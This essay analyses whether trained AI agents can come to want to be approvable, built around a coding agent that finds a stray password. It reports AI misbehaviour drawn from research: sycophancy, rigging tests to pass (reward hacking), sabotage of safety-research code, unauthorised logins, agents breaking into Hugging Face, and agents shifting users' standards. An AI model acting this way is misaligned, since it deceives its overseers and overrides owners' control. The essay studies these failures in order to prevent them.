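Reward strengthens behaviour, but different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training and different behaviour afterwards. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. Agents trained on levels with coins in many different places did learn to collect them.

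Approval raises the same problem. Suppose that during training a coding agent came across hundreds of stray passwords and asked the owner about every one. Each time it earned a high reward, the rater approved, the work looked successful, informed people would have approved too, and the owner was better off. The agent might then have come to want any of these things:

- reward itself
- the rater's approval
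- the appearance of success
- being approvable
- the user's good

The agent might also have a mixture of these desires, or only a habit of asking. In the credentials example, we can separate the five by changing what the agent can do tonight. Suppose that nobody would ever find out about any of the following, that the user wants the agent to stay out of her database, and that logging in would only benefit her.

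| What the agent wants | It could change its own score | It could make a broken program pass its tests | It could log in and finish early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward itself | Changes it | Does so if this raises its score | Logs in if this raises its score |
| The rater's approval | Has no reason to | Does so | Logs in |
| The appearance of success | Has no reason to | Does so | Logs in |
| Being approvable | Leaves it alone | Reports the failure | Asks |
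| The user's good | Leaves it alone | Reports the failure | Logs in |

Here the user has replaced the rater as the person whose approval the agent wants. If she has said she would much rather hear about an unfinished job than a finished one, wanting her approval gives the agent a motive to admit failure, while wanting to seem successful doesn't. The last column shows that a desire for the user's good can't replace a desire to be approvable, because a kind agent with good judgement might still go where she has told it not to.

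In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will avoid unethical actions because it has "internalized good values", and not merely because Anthropic approves. *The Machines Lack Honour*, an essay on the character of AI systems, quotes this passage and complains that people think a lot about which values AI systems should have and much less about what causes values to emerge in them.

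Training on approval may even favour the wrong motive, because raters make mistakes. Suppose the agent can't repair a program. If it admits this, the rater gives it 0.5. If it rigs the tests, it gets 0 if the rater notices and 1 if she doesn't. If she notices with probability *c*, rigging the tests scores 1 − *c* on average, which is more than 0.5 when *c* is below 0.5. An agent that wants to be approvable then scores lower than one that wants approval, so training pushes the agent towards rigging the tests.

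If the rater usually notices, both agents do best by admitting failure, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Honesty might still have an advantage, since an agent that cheats whenever it expects to get away with it will sometimes be wrong. So careful raters could help, but only for the kinds of work they can check.

### Flattery

The best-known effect of training on fallible approval is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants. In one test they asked factual questions and then told the assistant they didn't think its answer was right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions.

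The researchers also examined about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for training. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People's ratings therefore explain some of the flattery, but probably not all of it, because one model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in small trials had seemed to like the new model, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The model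 lost the approval it had gained from people who saw a few of its answers once many people could see the pattern.

Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured flattery in 11 more recent models. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, but they rated its answers as better. Using their ratings as rewards would have reinforced the model's flattery.

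These studies show that training can produce behaviour that wins approval without deserving it, but not that the models want approval. A model that backs down whenever someone questions its answer may only have a habit of backing down, since many users would be more pleased if it stood by a correct answer. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, models avoided questions with unwelcome honest answers, which also fits badly with a simple desire for approval. A model that cared only about pleasing people could take the question and lie. Avoiding it looks more like a conflict between being honest and not causing displeasure, which is familiar to people who want to be approvable.

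### Byrnes on approval that nobody gives

People also learn from fallible praise, and many end up wanting to deserve it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain might produce social motives, has a theory of how this happens. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. He calls one part of this function "Approval Reward".

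Suppose Ann is talking to Bea, whom she likes and admires, and they are paying attention to each other. If Bea looks pleased, Ann's brain produces a reward, and if Bea looks displeased, it produces the opposite. The effect is stronger the more Bea matters to Ann. It then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Ann only imagines Bea's reaction. An imagined reaction is less rewarding than a real one, but Ann can imagine one whenever she likes. She gets into the habit of checking how she would look to people she admires, perhaps thousands of times a day and often without noticing. When she thinks they would be impressed, she feels proud.

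Approval Reward therefore works when Ann is alone, because a thought is enough to trigger it. Knowing that Bea will never find out doesn't immediately stop it, just as knowing that a spider can't escape from a sealed box doesn't immediately stop someone from fearing it. Byrnes adds that thoughts about ourselves are often thoughts about how others see us. He thinks this is why the desires we are glad to have are mostly ones our friends and heroes would admire.

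He contrasts this with a robot whose trainer secretly presses a reward button whenever she sees it following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and to be deceptive underneath. Ann can feel bad about a lie that nobody discovers because her reward depends partly on what she is thinking, whereas the robot's depends only on what the trainer sees. Human raters are in much the same position as the trainer, since they usually judge an agent by its output.

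The theory is speculative, since Byrnes attributes the effect to groups of cells deep in the brain that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet identified. Even if he is right, Approval Reward doesn't by itself produce Smith's desire to be praiseworthy. Ann imagines an audience of friends and heroes, who may admire silly or cruel things, rather than an impartial one. Byrnes observes that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Someone with Approval Reward still has to learn to discount bad judges. But the theory does explain how a creature that starts by wanting smiles could come to care about reactions that will never happen.

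Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people disagree so much about whether AI will be safe. Pessimists often imagine an AI that wants certain outcomes and judges everything else, including its own desires, by whether it helps bring them about. If it wants to cure cancer, it has a reason to keep wanting this until it succeeds, and so a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals. Most people aren't like this. They are often glad that their values have changed since they were young, and if someone dislikes the way they are helping, they usually try another way. Byrnes thinks both attitudes come mainly from Approval Reward. Optimists expect AI systems to share these attitudes, while pessimists assume, often without saying so, that AI systems will have no Approval Reward.

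For systems that get their abilities mostly from reinforcement learning, Byrnes agrees with the pessimists. He expects Approval Reward to be absent unless programmers deliberately write it into the reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that. But language models learn by imitating people who have Approval Reward, and he grants that they show some of the same behaviour. He takes no position on whether this behaviour would survive in more capable models, partly because he doubts that language models will lead to human-level general intelligence. The coding agent is a mixed case, since it learned first from human writing and then from reward.

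Byrnes isn't sure that building Approval Reward into an AI would be wise. A very powerful AI that wanted people's admiration might brainwash them to get it. People's good behaviour might also depend on a slight chance of getting caught, which would disappear if nobody could catch the AI. He considers his own honesty as evidence against this. He would hate to be caught in a lie, even by someone who wouldn't mind, yet annoying people hardly bothers him when he is sure he is right. So he seems to care about meeting his own standards. He tentatively concludes that this kind of pride could survive great differences in power, but only if the AI's motives develop the right way.

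Byrnes is more pessimistic about choosing someone for the AI to please. Suppose we arrange for it to care about Hugh's approval. Hugh will have shown his approval every time he approved, but honesty will have played a part only some of those times. Seeming honest is also probably easier to learn than being honest, because how the AI comes across affects what Hugh does next. Byrnes would rather start with something the AI enjoys anyway, such as clearing up its own confusions, and hope that this grows into pride in telling people the truth. That may be a better way to get honesty, but it is less obvious what an agent would have to enjoy to end up respecting owners' control over their databases.

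### When the caregiver leaves

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated one way a learner could keep valuing what someone else used to reward. Their learner moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. It lost 0.045 in reward for each step forward. A "caregiver" gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached the green square, but left after 6,000 rounds.

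With the caregiver gone, an ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the green square, because it was still learning and moving brought only penalties. A frozen agent would have kept going there, just as a coding agent with frozen weights keeps its trained behaviour when no rater is present. Persistence in a frozen agent is therefore weak evidence that it has adopted anyone's values, because its policy couldn't have changed.

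Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner a second network, which learned from the caregiver's rewards to predict the reward she would give for each action. The learner received her rewards while she was present and the network's predictions after she left. It kept reaching the green square as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed. After training with one obstacle, it could also use the predictions to learn to cope with five in her absence, and it did significantly better than a frozen copy.

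In another version, a second player could reach the green square only if the learner moved a boulder out of the way, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when the second player got there. After the caregiver left, a learner with the prediction network kept helping, but one without it soon stopped.

The method failed when the prediction network was trained on only a twelfth of the data. The learner went round in loops, collecting more and more predicted reward while reaching the green square less often. Its internal standard no longer matched the caregiver's, and nobody was there to correct it.

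Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare the prediction network to the model that predicts raters' judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The comparison fits training, but developers normally release an agent without that model. The released agent then has no internal caregiver to consult unless its own network has learned to predict such judgments.

Even predicting rewards perfectly wouldn't be enough for approvability. A caregiver who could see only part of the grid might reward what merely looked like success, and a network that predicted her rewards perfectly would do the same. Similarly, an agent that had internalised the reactions of hurried raters would keep trying to satisfy hurried raters. To want to be approvable, it would have to care how they would react if they knew what they had missed.

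The simulations also show how a learner can mistake a means for an end. If the caregiver had rewarded the learner as soon as it moved the boulder, it would have learned to value moving boulders, whether or not this helped anyone. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded for asking permission may come to value asking. It would then wake the user even when she had already left it clear permission.

### The same cheating, with and without permission

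*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, found that how developers described an action changed what a model learned from being rewarded for it. The study examined reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks where such cheating was possible. One way to cheat was to make a program quit before its tests had run, in a way that counted as passing them.

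The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings. When researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. In other training runs, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

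A simple desire for reward does not easily explain this difference, because similar cheating earned reward in both conditions. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct. When it cheated without permission, training also strengthened its tendency toward that other conduct. Permission weakened the association.

An agent that wants to be approvable has to distinguish between what people allow and what they don't, and the result suggests that networks can represent this difference in a way that affects what they learn. But a network can represent the difference without caring about it, and the model without permission cheated anyway. It may have learned to behave like someone who breaks rules, though a novelist can write such a character well without wanting to break rules herself. The result also doesn't show that the model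 with permission wanted to stay within what was allowed, since all the cheating it could gain from was allowed.

The method could still help prevent some bad motives. Suppose developers tell coding agents that they may use any password they find during certain exercises. The agents might then learn to use stray passwords without also learning to disregard owners. For the user's sake, though, they would have to notice that nobody has given them that permission tonight.

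Incidents outside such experiments are harder to interpret. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the test's scorer worked. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Understanding a scorer would help an agent that wanted reward or one that wanted to seem successful, and almost any desire that an agent put above being approvable might lead it to exceed its authority. Researchers have to change one thing at a time to tell these motives apart.

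### Ward's test for intentions

Ward and colleagues propose a definition of intention that suggests which changes to make. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if her car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

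More formally, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative policy, and *U* the agent's utility, which measures how far it gets what it wants. The agent intends a set of outcomes *Y* if

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π],

where E stands for the expected value and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. The condition about smaller sets keeps out side effects while allowing for several reasons at once. For example, Alice might donate to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, though she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but not the newsletter that the charity starts sending her. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the outcomes are fixed, because an agent may intend something in some circumstances and get it by luck in others.

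Suppose two coding agents want to finish on time, but one also wants the user's approval and the other also wants to be approvable. Each desire has a strength of 1, and the user has a 0.90 chance of discovering an unauthorised login. Logging in without authorisation gives a 0.90 chance of finishing, a 0.10 chance of approval and a 0.10 chance of being approvable. Asking first gives a 0.40 chance of finishing, a 0.95 chance of approval and a 0.95 chance of being approvable. Both agents ask, because each gets 0.40 + 0.95 = 1.35 from asking and 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00 from logging in.

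We can hold the user's actual approval constant while approvability varies. If a fault has wiped the access log, she is as likely to be pleased after a login as after a question, although she would still object to the login if she knew about it. We can also hold approvability constant while actual approval varies. If she granted access last month but has forgotten, she will probably be cross when she sees the login, although she would approve if she remembered.

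| | Value of logging in for the agent that wants approval | Value of logging in for the agent that wants to be approvable |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Her approval is fixed | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| Approvability is fixed | 1.00 | 1.85 |

Asking is still worth 1.35 in every case. The agent that wants approval therefore logs in without asking when the log is gone, and the agent that wants to be approvable does so when the user has really given permission. Each agent stops asking only when it can get what it wants without asking.

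Similar changes would distinguish the other motives. During training, researchers could tell the agent that it will get full marks whatever it does, and see whether it still asks. They could also have it work on a perfect copy of the database, so that a mistake could do no damage. An agent that asked only because it wanted to protect the user's records would stop asking, but one that wanted to be approvable would keep asking if the user still objected to anyone reading them.

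We can't directly observe a real agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. In this version, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change what the agent does. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always chooses the best policy and changes its policy only when that benefits it. In CoinRun, the original agent still went to the end of the level when the coin was placed right in front of it, so getting the coin wasn't by itself its reason for going there.

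They also tried the behavioural version on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They conclude that it had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions because it intended the user to learn how to make explosives. It is much more likely that the extra sentence made the request look more suspicious. Telling a coding agent that nobody will read the access log could have a similar effect, because the agent might suspect a test or take the remark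 as a hint. Researchers would need to convey the same fact in many ways, preferably by letting the agent discover it on the computer.

The test also doesn't distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them. Likewise, a coding agent might intend to be approvable only because it expects developers to retrain agents that aren't. Researchers could make it believe that nobody will retrain it and see whether it still asks. If it does, they have ruled out one further purpose, though there may be others they haven't thought of.

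## Which properties must the agent's motivation have?

Suppose training gives a coding agent a desire like this. When the agent finds the password, it could have no reason to ask the user, because it wants something slightly different from being approvable. It could have a reason to ask, but one that the deadline outweighs. Or it could have a strong reason to ask but log in anyway, because it never connected the password with its owner. So a property of the agent's motivation may affect whether the reason exists, how much it weighs, or whether the agent acts on it.

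These failures look the same from outside, but developers would have to fix them differently. Teaching an agent to notice who owns a database helps if the agent already cares how the owner would react. Otherwise, the agent will know who the owner is and still break in.

### What the desire is for

An agent that only wants approval loses its reason to ask once it can hide the login. So whether an agent has a reason to ask when nobody will find out depends on what it wants.

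The agent's motivation also affects which reasons it acts on. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying "gets things right", whereas someone who gives the same amount to look good does not. Both donors do what they have reason to do, but only the first does it for that reason. An agent that asks permission in order to win praise is like the second donor.

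An agent might instead want a high score from whatever grades its work. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers consider giving AI systems what they want when doing so takes few resources, as long as nobody catches the system behaving dangerously. A developer can satisfy a desire for a high score by typing one in. This wouldn't satisfy a desire to be approvable, because it doesn't change what an informed user would think of the login. The proposal might make a score-seeking agent less dangerous, but it would only give the agent a reason to avoid getting caught, which does little to protect a user who is asleep and can't catch it.

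### Wanting to be approvable for its own sake

An agent might want to be approvable only as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining, or only as a sign of something else. Dealy (2024), in *On Giving Yourself a Sign*, gives the example of Tom, who has texted his crush Judy to ask whether she likes him. He hopes for a "yes", but only because it would be evidence that she does. Her reply wouldn't make her like him.

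Producing such a sign yourself usually makes it worthless as evidence, as Tom would find if he typed the "yes" on his own phone. Dealy describes an exception. Donny believes that a nearly infallible predictor has already mailed him a million dollars if and only if she foresaw that he would bowl a strike tonight. A strike can't cause her to have sent the money, but it would be a sign that she did. Dealy argues that Donny has a reason to bowl, because he wants a strike, bowling is a way to get one, and we could fairly ask him why if he stayed at home for no reason.

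Dealy writes about subjective reasons, which depend on what an agent believes. In this sense, a man who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason to take a sip. Dealy also thinks that reasons are inferior when they come from wanting something merely as a sign of something else, and that reasons from wanting something for its own sake can override them.

A coding agent could want to be approvable the way Donny wants a strike. Suppose it believes that its developer has already decided which models to keep running, by predicting which would be approvable. Being approvable tonight would then be a sign that it will keep running. If Dealy is right, the agent has a subjective reason to ask the user, so even this kind of reason doesn't require a final desire. But Dealy points out that such a desire tends to vanish along with the belief behind it. If the agent learned that the developer had chosen at random,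 it would lose its reason to ask, even though the user's claim to her database would be as good as before.

It is more doubtful whether the agent has a normative reason, one that doesn't depend on its beliefs. Schroeder's definition doesn't require a final desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake. On Hubin's view, however, only final desires give reasons, so an agent that wants to be approvable merely as a means or a sign has no reason to ask unless asking serves one of its final desires.

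It is harmless for an agent to want the user's thanks only as a sign that it is approvable. Such an agent gains nothing by forging thanks, because forged thanks wouldn't show that it is approvable. But if training leads the agent to want thanks for their own sake, it could gain by forging them.

### Whose reactions count

If the audience doesn't include the customers whose records are in the user's database, the desire gives the agent no reason to consider them, unless the user would object on their behalf.

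Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, worries about AI systems that care about too few beings or too many. One system might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, while another might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He thinks people's concern for others depends partly on inborn cues, such as faces, ways of walking and the sound of speech. People also shut others out when that feels better than sympathising with them, often without realising it.

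A coding agent gets hardly any of these cues. It knows the user through her messages and knows her customers as rows in a table. The customers never rate its work, so training on ratings gives it little chance to learn that they matter.

An agent might also want approval from the wrong audience. A commenter on Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) asks what would happen if copies of an AI wanted each other's approval rather than people's. Copies that all like finishing jobs early might admire a clever login. Each copy would still want to be approvable, but that desire would no longer give it a reason to meet the user's expectation.

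### Changing what people approve of

An agent that works with the user every day can influence her standards. Suppose it campaigns for the use of stray passwords until the chance that an unauthorised login is approvable rises from 0.10 to 0.95, the same chance as if it asked.

If the agent wants to be approvable by whatever standards people come to hold, it no longer has a reason of this kind to ask. This desire, together with its desire to finish, also gave it a reason to run the campaign, which lets it finish early and still be approvable. If it wants to be approvable by the standards people hold now, the campaign doesn't help, because the chance stays at 0.10 and the user as she is today would also object to the campaign.

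Byrnes discusses a similar contrast from the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. An agent that tries to get a good evaluation from a person in the future has an incentive to deceive or brainwash her. If the agent's plans are instead evaluated by her present judgement, a plan to brainwash her usually gets a low score. Byrnes thinks people sometimes work this way. For example, Alex admires Hugh, who loves honesty. Alex could impress Hugh later by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest, but when Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh as he is now, appalled by it.

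The definition of "approvable" excludes approval gained by manipulation, but people's standards can change without manipulation. For example, thousands of agents might openly use passwords they found, do no damage and apologise politely, until people stopped minding. In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes considers an AI that respects social norms at every step while the norms drift towards what it wants for other reasons. He replies that an AI that cared about its conduct would probably notice the overall pattern and object to it, though he can't guarantee this. An agent that judges its conduct by people's present standards has a firmer reason not to encourage the drift, if people would object to that drift now.

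Going by present standards also has a drawback, because people sometimes change their minds for the better. Suppose that after years of careful debate, people conclude that agents repairing a program shouldn't read customers' names. An agent that still goes by the old standards would have no reason of this kind to stop reading them, even if the new expectation is legitimate.

This problem is smaller than it seems. If the user grants access tomorrow, her standards haven't changed, because she already thought that access was hers to give. She may also think now that others should respect her later opinions. But her present standards can't allow for a change of mind that she would now reject, however good the arguments for it are.

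Demski raises two further problems. A user can't inspect every plan an agent considers, since there could be billions, so the agent has to rely on a learned imitation of her judgement, and the imitation may be wrong. The imitation also limits the agent to plans that she understands. If the best repair uses a technique she has never heard of, she has no opinion of it for the agent to consult.

Paul Christiano, the researcher who proposed approval-directed agents, suggested that the person judging them could have more resources. According to Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the judge might hypothetically have hindsight, many assistants and a very long time to think. This could solve the problem with unfamiliar techniques. But under the proposal, the agent can also advise on how to define a better judge, which gives it another way to influence the standard. And the less the imagined judge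 resembles the user, the easier it becomes to conclude that she would approve of the login after thinking about it for a year.

A compromise is to go by the standards that people would reach through changes they would accept now if they knew how those changes would come about. The user might be happy for a public debate about privacy to change her mind, but not for her coding agent to wear her down. An agent with this desire could follow moral improvements in people's standards without having a reason to make those standards more convenient for itself. But it would have to predict which changes people would accept, and people with bad standards may refuse to listen to the arguments that would improve their standards.

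The compromise seems better than either alternative, as long as the agent follows present standards when it is unsure. A user can more easily correct an agent with outdated standards than notice that an agent has changed her own standards.

Even with fixed standards, an agent that wants to be approvable as often as possible might log in tonight without permission because what it learned would make it more approvable on fifty later jobs. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, describes a different kind of motive. A person with a rule against lying may refuse to lie now even if this means she will tell five lies later. Carlsmith suggests we could describe her as caring, at each moment, about not lying at that moment, rather than about minimising the number of lies she tells.

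A desire theorist can describe the agent in the same way. If the agent wants what it is doing now to be approvable, that desire counts only against logging in tonight. The fifty later jobs may give it a reason to log in, but only through some other desire.

### Persistence

On a desire-based theory, the agent must want to be approvable when it chooses. If a long task or a new instruction removes that desire, the agent loses the reason too, even if it had the desire earlier. The agent can have the reason now even if the desire won't last, but people can rely on it to have the same reason tomorrow only if the desire persists.

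*Desire's Own Reasons* argues that people tend to keep or drop a desire depending on whether getting what they want satisfies them. Someone may stop wanting to go to rock concerts after several disappointing ones. An agent with frozen weights is unlikely to lose a desire this way. It is more likely to lose one because of what it reads. By the third day of a job, its record might contain ten thousand lines of commands and error messages and only one line about permission, and that line may no longer affect what the agent does.

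Working alone could also make an agent behave worse. Byrnes imagines a pessimist who argues that pride in behaving well needs occasional real contact with others, because people start behaving badly in isolation and when nobody can check their power. His optimist replies that programmers might be able to change whatever makes humans need such contact. Neither is describing a frozen language model. But an agent that behaves well during an hour's conversation may not behave well after a week without any conversation, so developers need to test both situations.

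### Strength

On the proportional view, the reason to ask outweighs the deadline only if a strong desire supports it. Even on Schroeder's Recursive View, an agent that badly wants to finish needs a fairly strong desire in order to act on the reason.

The desire can also be too strong. Carlsmith doubts that developers should give AI systems absolute prohibitions. An agent with an absolute rule against lying might become obsessed with avoiding the slightest risk of lying, and an agent with several absolute rules might find that every option breaks one. Carlsmith concludes that the motives that restrain an AI should have finite weight, strong enough that other goals don't override them but not so strong that the AI becomes useless.

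Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that an informed user would object if the agent opened an ordinary project file. Asking first removes this risk but lowers the chance of finishing on time by 0.05. If the agent's desire to be approvable is as strong as its desire to finish on time, the reason to ask weighs 0.001 and the reason to go ahead weighs 0.05. If the desire to be approvable is more than fifty times as strong, the agent ought to ask about every such file.

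This calculation leaves out how the user would feel about two hundred messages in one night. She would soon disapprove of the agent for sending them, so an agent that wants to be approvable has a reason to stop, however strong that desire is. An absolute ban on unauthorised access would give it no such reason. An agent that wants to be approvable could still be too cautious, though, if it underestimated how much its questions annoyed people.

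### Recognising what others expect

An agent needs some ability to recognise expectations to have a reason to meet others' legitimate expectations, since a system that can't represent people's reactions can't want to be approvable. But an agent can have a reason without noticing it, so this ability mainly affects whether the agent acts on the reason.

Carlsmith thinks learned agents have an advantage here. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing early in training, so these concepts are more likely to shape what they later want. He adds that an agent can understand a concept without caring about it.

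An agent can also care about an expectation but fail to notice that it applies to a particular choice. A doctor who knows that her patient is allergic to penicillin, and cares about him, may still prescribe it out of habit. A coding agent may say, when asked, that finding a password doesn't give it permission to use it, then use one an hour later, midway through a long task, while dealing with a failed test. This agent needs something that makes it stop and check who has authorised the step, rather than more training on good values.

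| Property | Needed for | How it fails in a learned agent | Evidence that the agent has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a desire to be approvable | The reason to exist when nobody will find out | The agent wants praise or a high score | It still asks after someone has guaranteed it both |
| It is a final desire | The reason to exist, on Hubin's view; otherwise, for the reason to be secure | The agent only wants to avoid retraining | It still asks when it believes nobody will retrain it |
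| The audience includes outsiders | Reasons to meet outsiders' expectations to exist | Only users and developers count | It protects strangers' records from a user who wants to see them |
| The agent doesn't try to alter standards | The reason to exist when the agent could make people more tolerant | The agent gets people used to what it wants to do | It passes up easy chances to make users more lenient |
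| Persistence | The reason to exist at each moment | Long records, new instructions or isolation remove the desire | It makes the same choice on the third day, alone, as in the first hour |
| Strength | Weight, on the proportional view; action, on either view | The desire to finish is stronger | It still asks as the deadline matters more, but not about trifles |
| Recognising expectations | Action, and to some degree existence | The agent can state the expectation but ignores it when choosing a command | It asks about unfamiliar kinds of access, and stops when it has permission |

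### When legitimate expectations conflict

People may legitimately expect incompatible things of an agent that has all these properties. Suppose the user reaches the coding agent through a service run by another company, the operator, which has promised its clients that no agent will message them between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The developer that trained the agent expects it to get permission before using credentials, and the people whose records are in the database expect strangers to stay out. The user expects the same, but she also needs the program by morning and would rather be woken than miss her deadline.

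The agent can log in, message her at midnight or ask her at seven. Here are some invented chances that each party would approve, if informed:

| | Developer | Operator | User | Customers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Message at midnight | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Ask at seven | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

If everyone's reaction counts equally, the agent is most approvable if it waits until seven. If the user's reaction counts twice as much as anyone else's, waiting and messaging both score 0.78, and if it counts for more than that, the agent ought to message her and wake her. If it matters most that nobody strongly disapproves, the agent ought to wait, because the lowest score is 0.60 for waiting and 0.20 for messaging.

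Logging in ranks last on every method of combining different people's reactions, so an agent with this desire clearly has most reason not to use the password. Whether it has most reason to wake the user depends on which method its desire uses. Two agents could therefore both want to be approvable and have most reason to do different things.

Some of this conflict disappears once we ask what each party is entitled to decide. The operator is entitled to make rules about messages on its own service, but not to decide who enters the user's database. The operator might also gladly make an exception if it knew that this client would rather wake up.

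People can also be disappointed by what an agent does without thinking badly of the agent. If you promised to visit two friends and one falls ill, the other may be sorry to miss you but understand why you went to the hospital. Someone can still approve of an agent that had to let them down if it chose sensibly, explained itself promptly and did what it could to put things right.

Other conflicts are harder. Suppose that during the repair the agent discovers that anyone can read the customers' addresses online. The customers can legitimately expect a warning, and the user can legitimately expect the agent not to discuss her business with outsiders. The agent should probably tell her first and urge her to warn them. But if she refuses, it may have no option that everyone would approve of.

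If the agent has a separate desire to be approvable to each person, what it ought to do may depend on which of these desires is strongest. Training may have made its desire to be approvable to users much stronger, because users rate its work and their customers don't. If it instead wants to be approvable to a single impartial spectator, it needs to know whether the spectator thinks the warning matters more than confidentiality, and it can't learn this from its desire to be approvable.

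### Reasons without the desire

Some researchers try to make agents sensitive to reasons without relying on a desire to be approvable. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose adding a filter to a reinforcement learner. Their example is an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a grid world. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and the agent can knock them off the bridge by walking into them.

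The filter contains rules that link facts to duties. If there is a person on the bridge (*B*), the agent should wait, and if someone is drowning (*D*), it should rescue them:

*B* → wait

*D* → rescue

At each step the filter checks which of these facts are true, works out what the rules require and removes every action that conflicts with it. The agent then uses what it has learned from reward to choose among the remaining actions.

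Sometimes a person on the bridge blocks the way to someone who is drowning. If the filter has no ranking for the two rules, it chooses one at random. Suppose it makes the agent wait. A "moral judge", who may be a human, then tells the agent that it should have rescued the person in the water because they were drowning. The filter ranks the rescue rule above the other, and from then on the agent attempts the rescue. If the filter had lacked the rescue rule, it would have added it in response to the judge's criticism.

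The coding agent might have a rule to ask the owner before using credentials that nobody has given it. This rule would stop the login even if the agent wanted only to finish its task. Anyone could look up which rule had stopped it, which is an advantage over a desire hidden in billions of weights. But choosing at random is a poor way to deal with a new conflict, and an agent that wanted to be approvable could at least consider how the people affected would react.

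Baum and colleagues assume that the filter receives the relevant facts and can identify which actions carry out each duty. This assumption is easy to meet in a grid world, but for a coding agent, most of the problem may be recognizing that a line in an old file is a password nobody gave it. They also left testing the filter to later work.

Nobody could write down every rule in advance. Muskalla (2025), in *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment*, suggests how a system could derive some rules from others. If a flood would be a reason to rescue villagers, cracks in the dam are already a reason to repair it. Muskalla requires that the cracks would cause the flood, that the repair would prevent it, and that the original duty aims to end the danger. The last condition blocks some absurd rules. A self-driving car should slow down near children, but it shouldn't try to keep children away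 from roads, because slowing down isn't meant to make them leave. By the same reasoning, a coding agent with a duty to stop a leak of records would also have a reason to close the gap beforehand. The method needs an accurate model of what causes what, and so far it doesn't allow for uncertainty.

A desire theorist may doubt that a filter gives the agent a reason to ask. If the agent is only the part that learned from reward, the filter blocks its actions as a locked door would, without giving it a motive. If the filter is part of the agent, the whole system is disposed to keep the filter's rules, and on the motivational theory that might amount to wanting to keep them. But someone who cared about the user's control over her database would also speak up if they noticed that the rules omit backups, whereas the filter would let the agent copy one.

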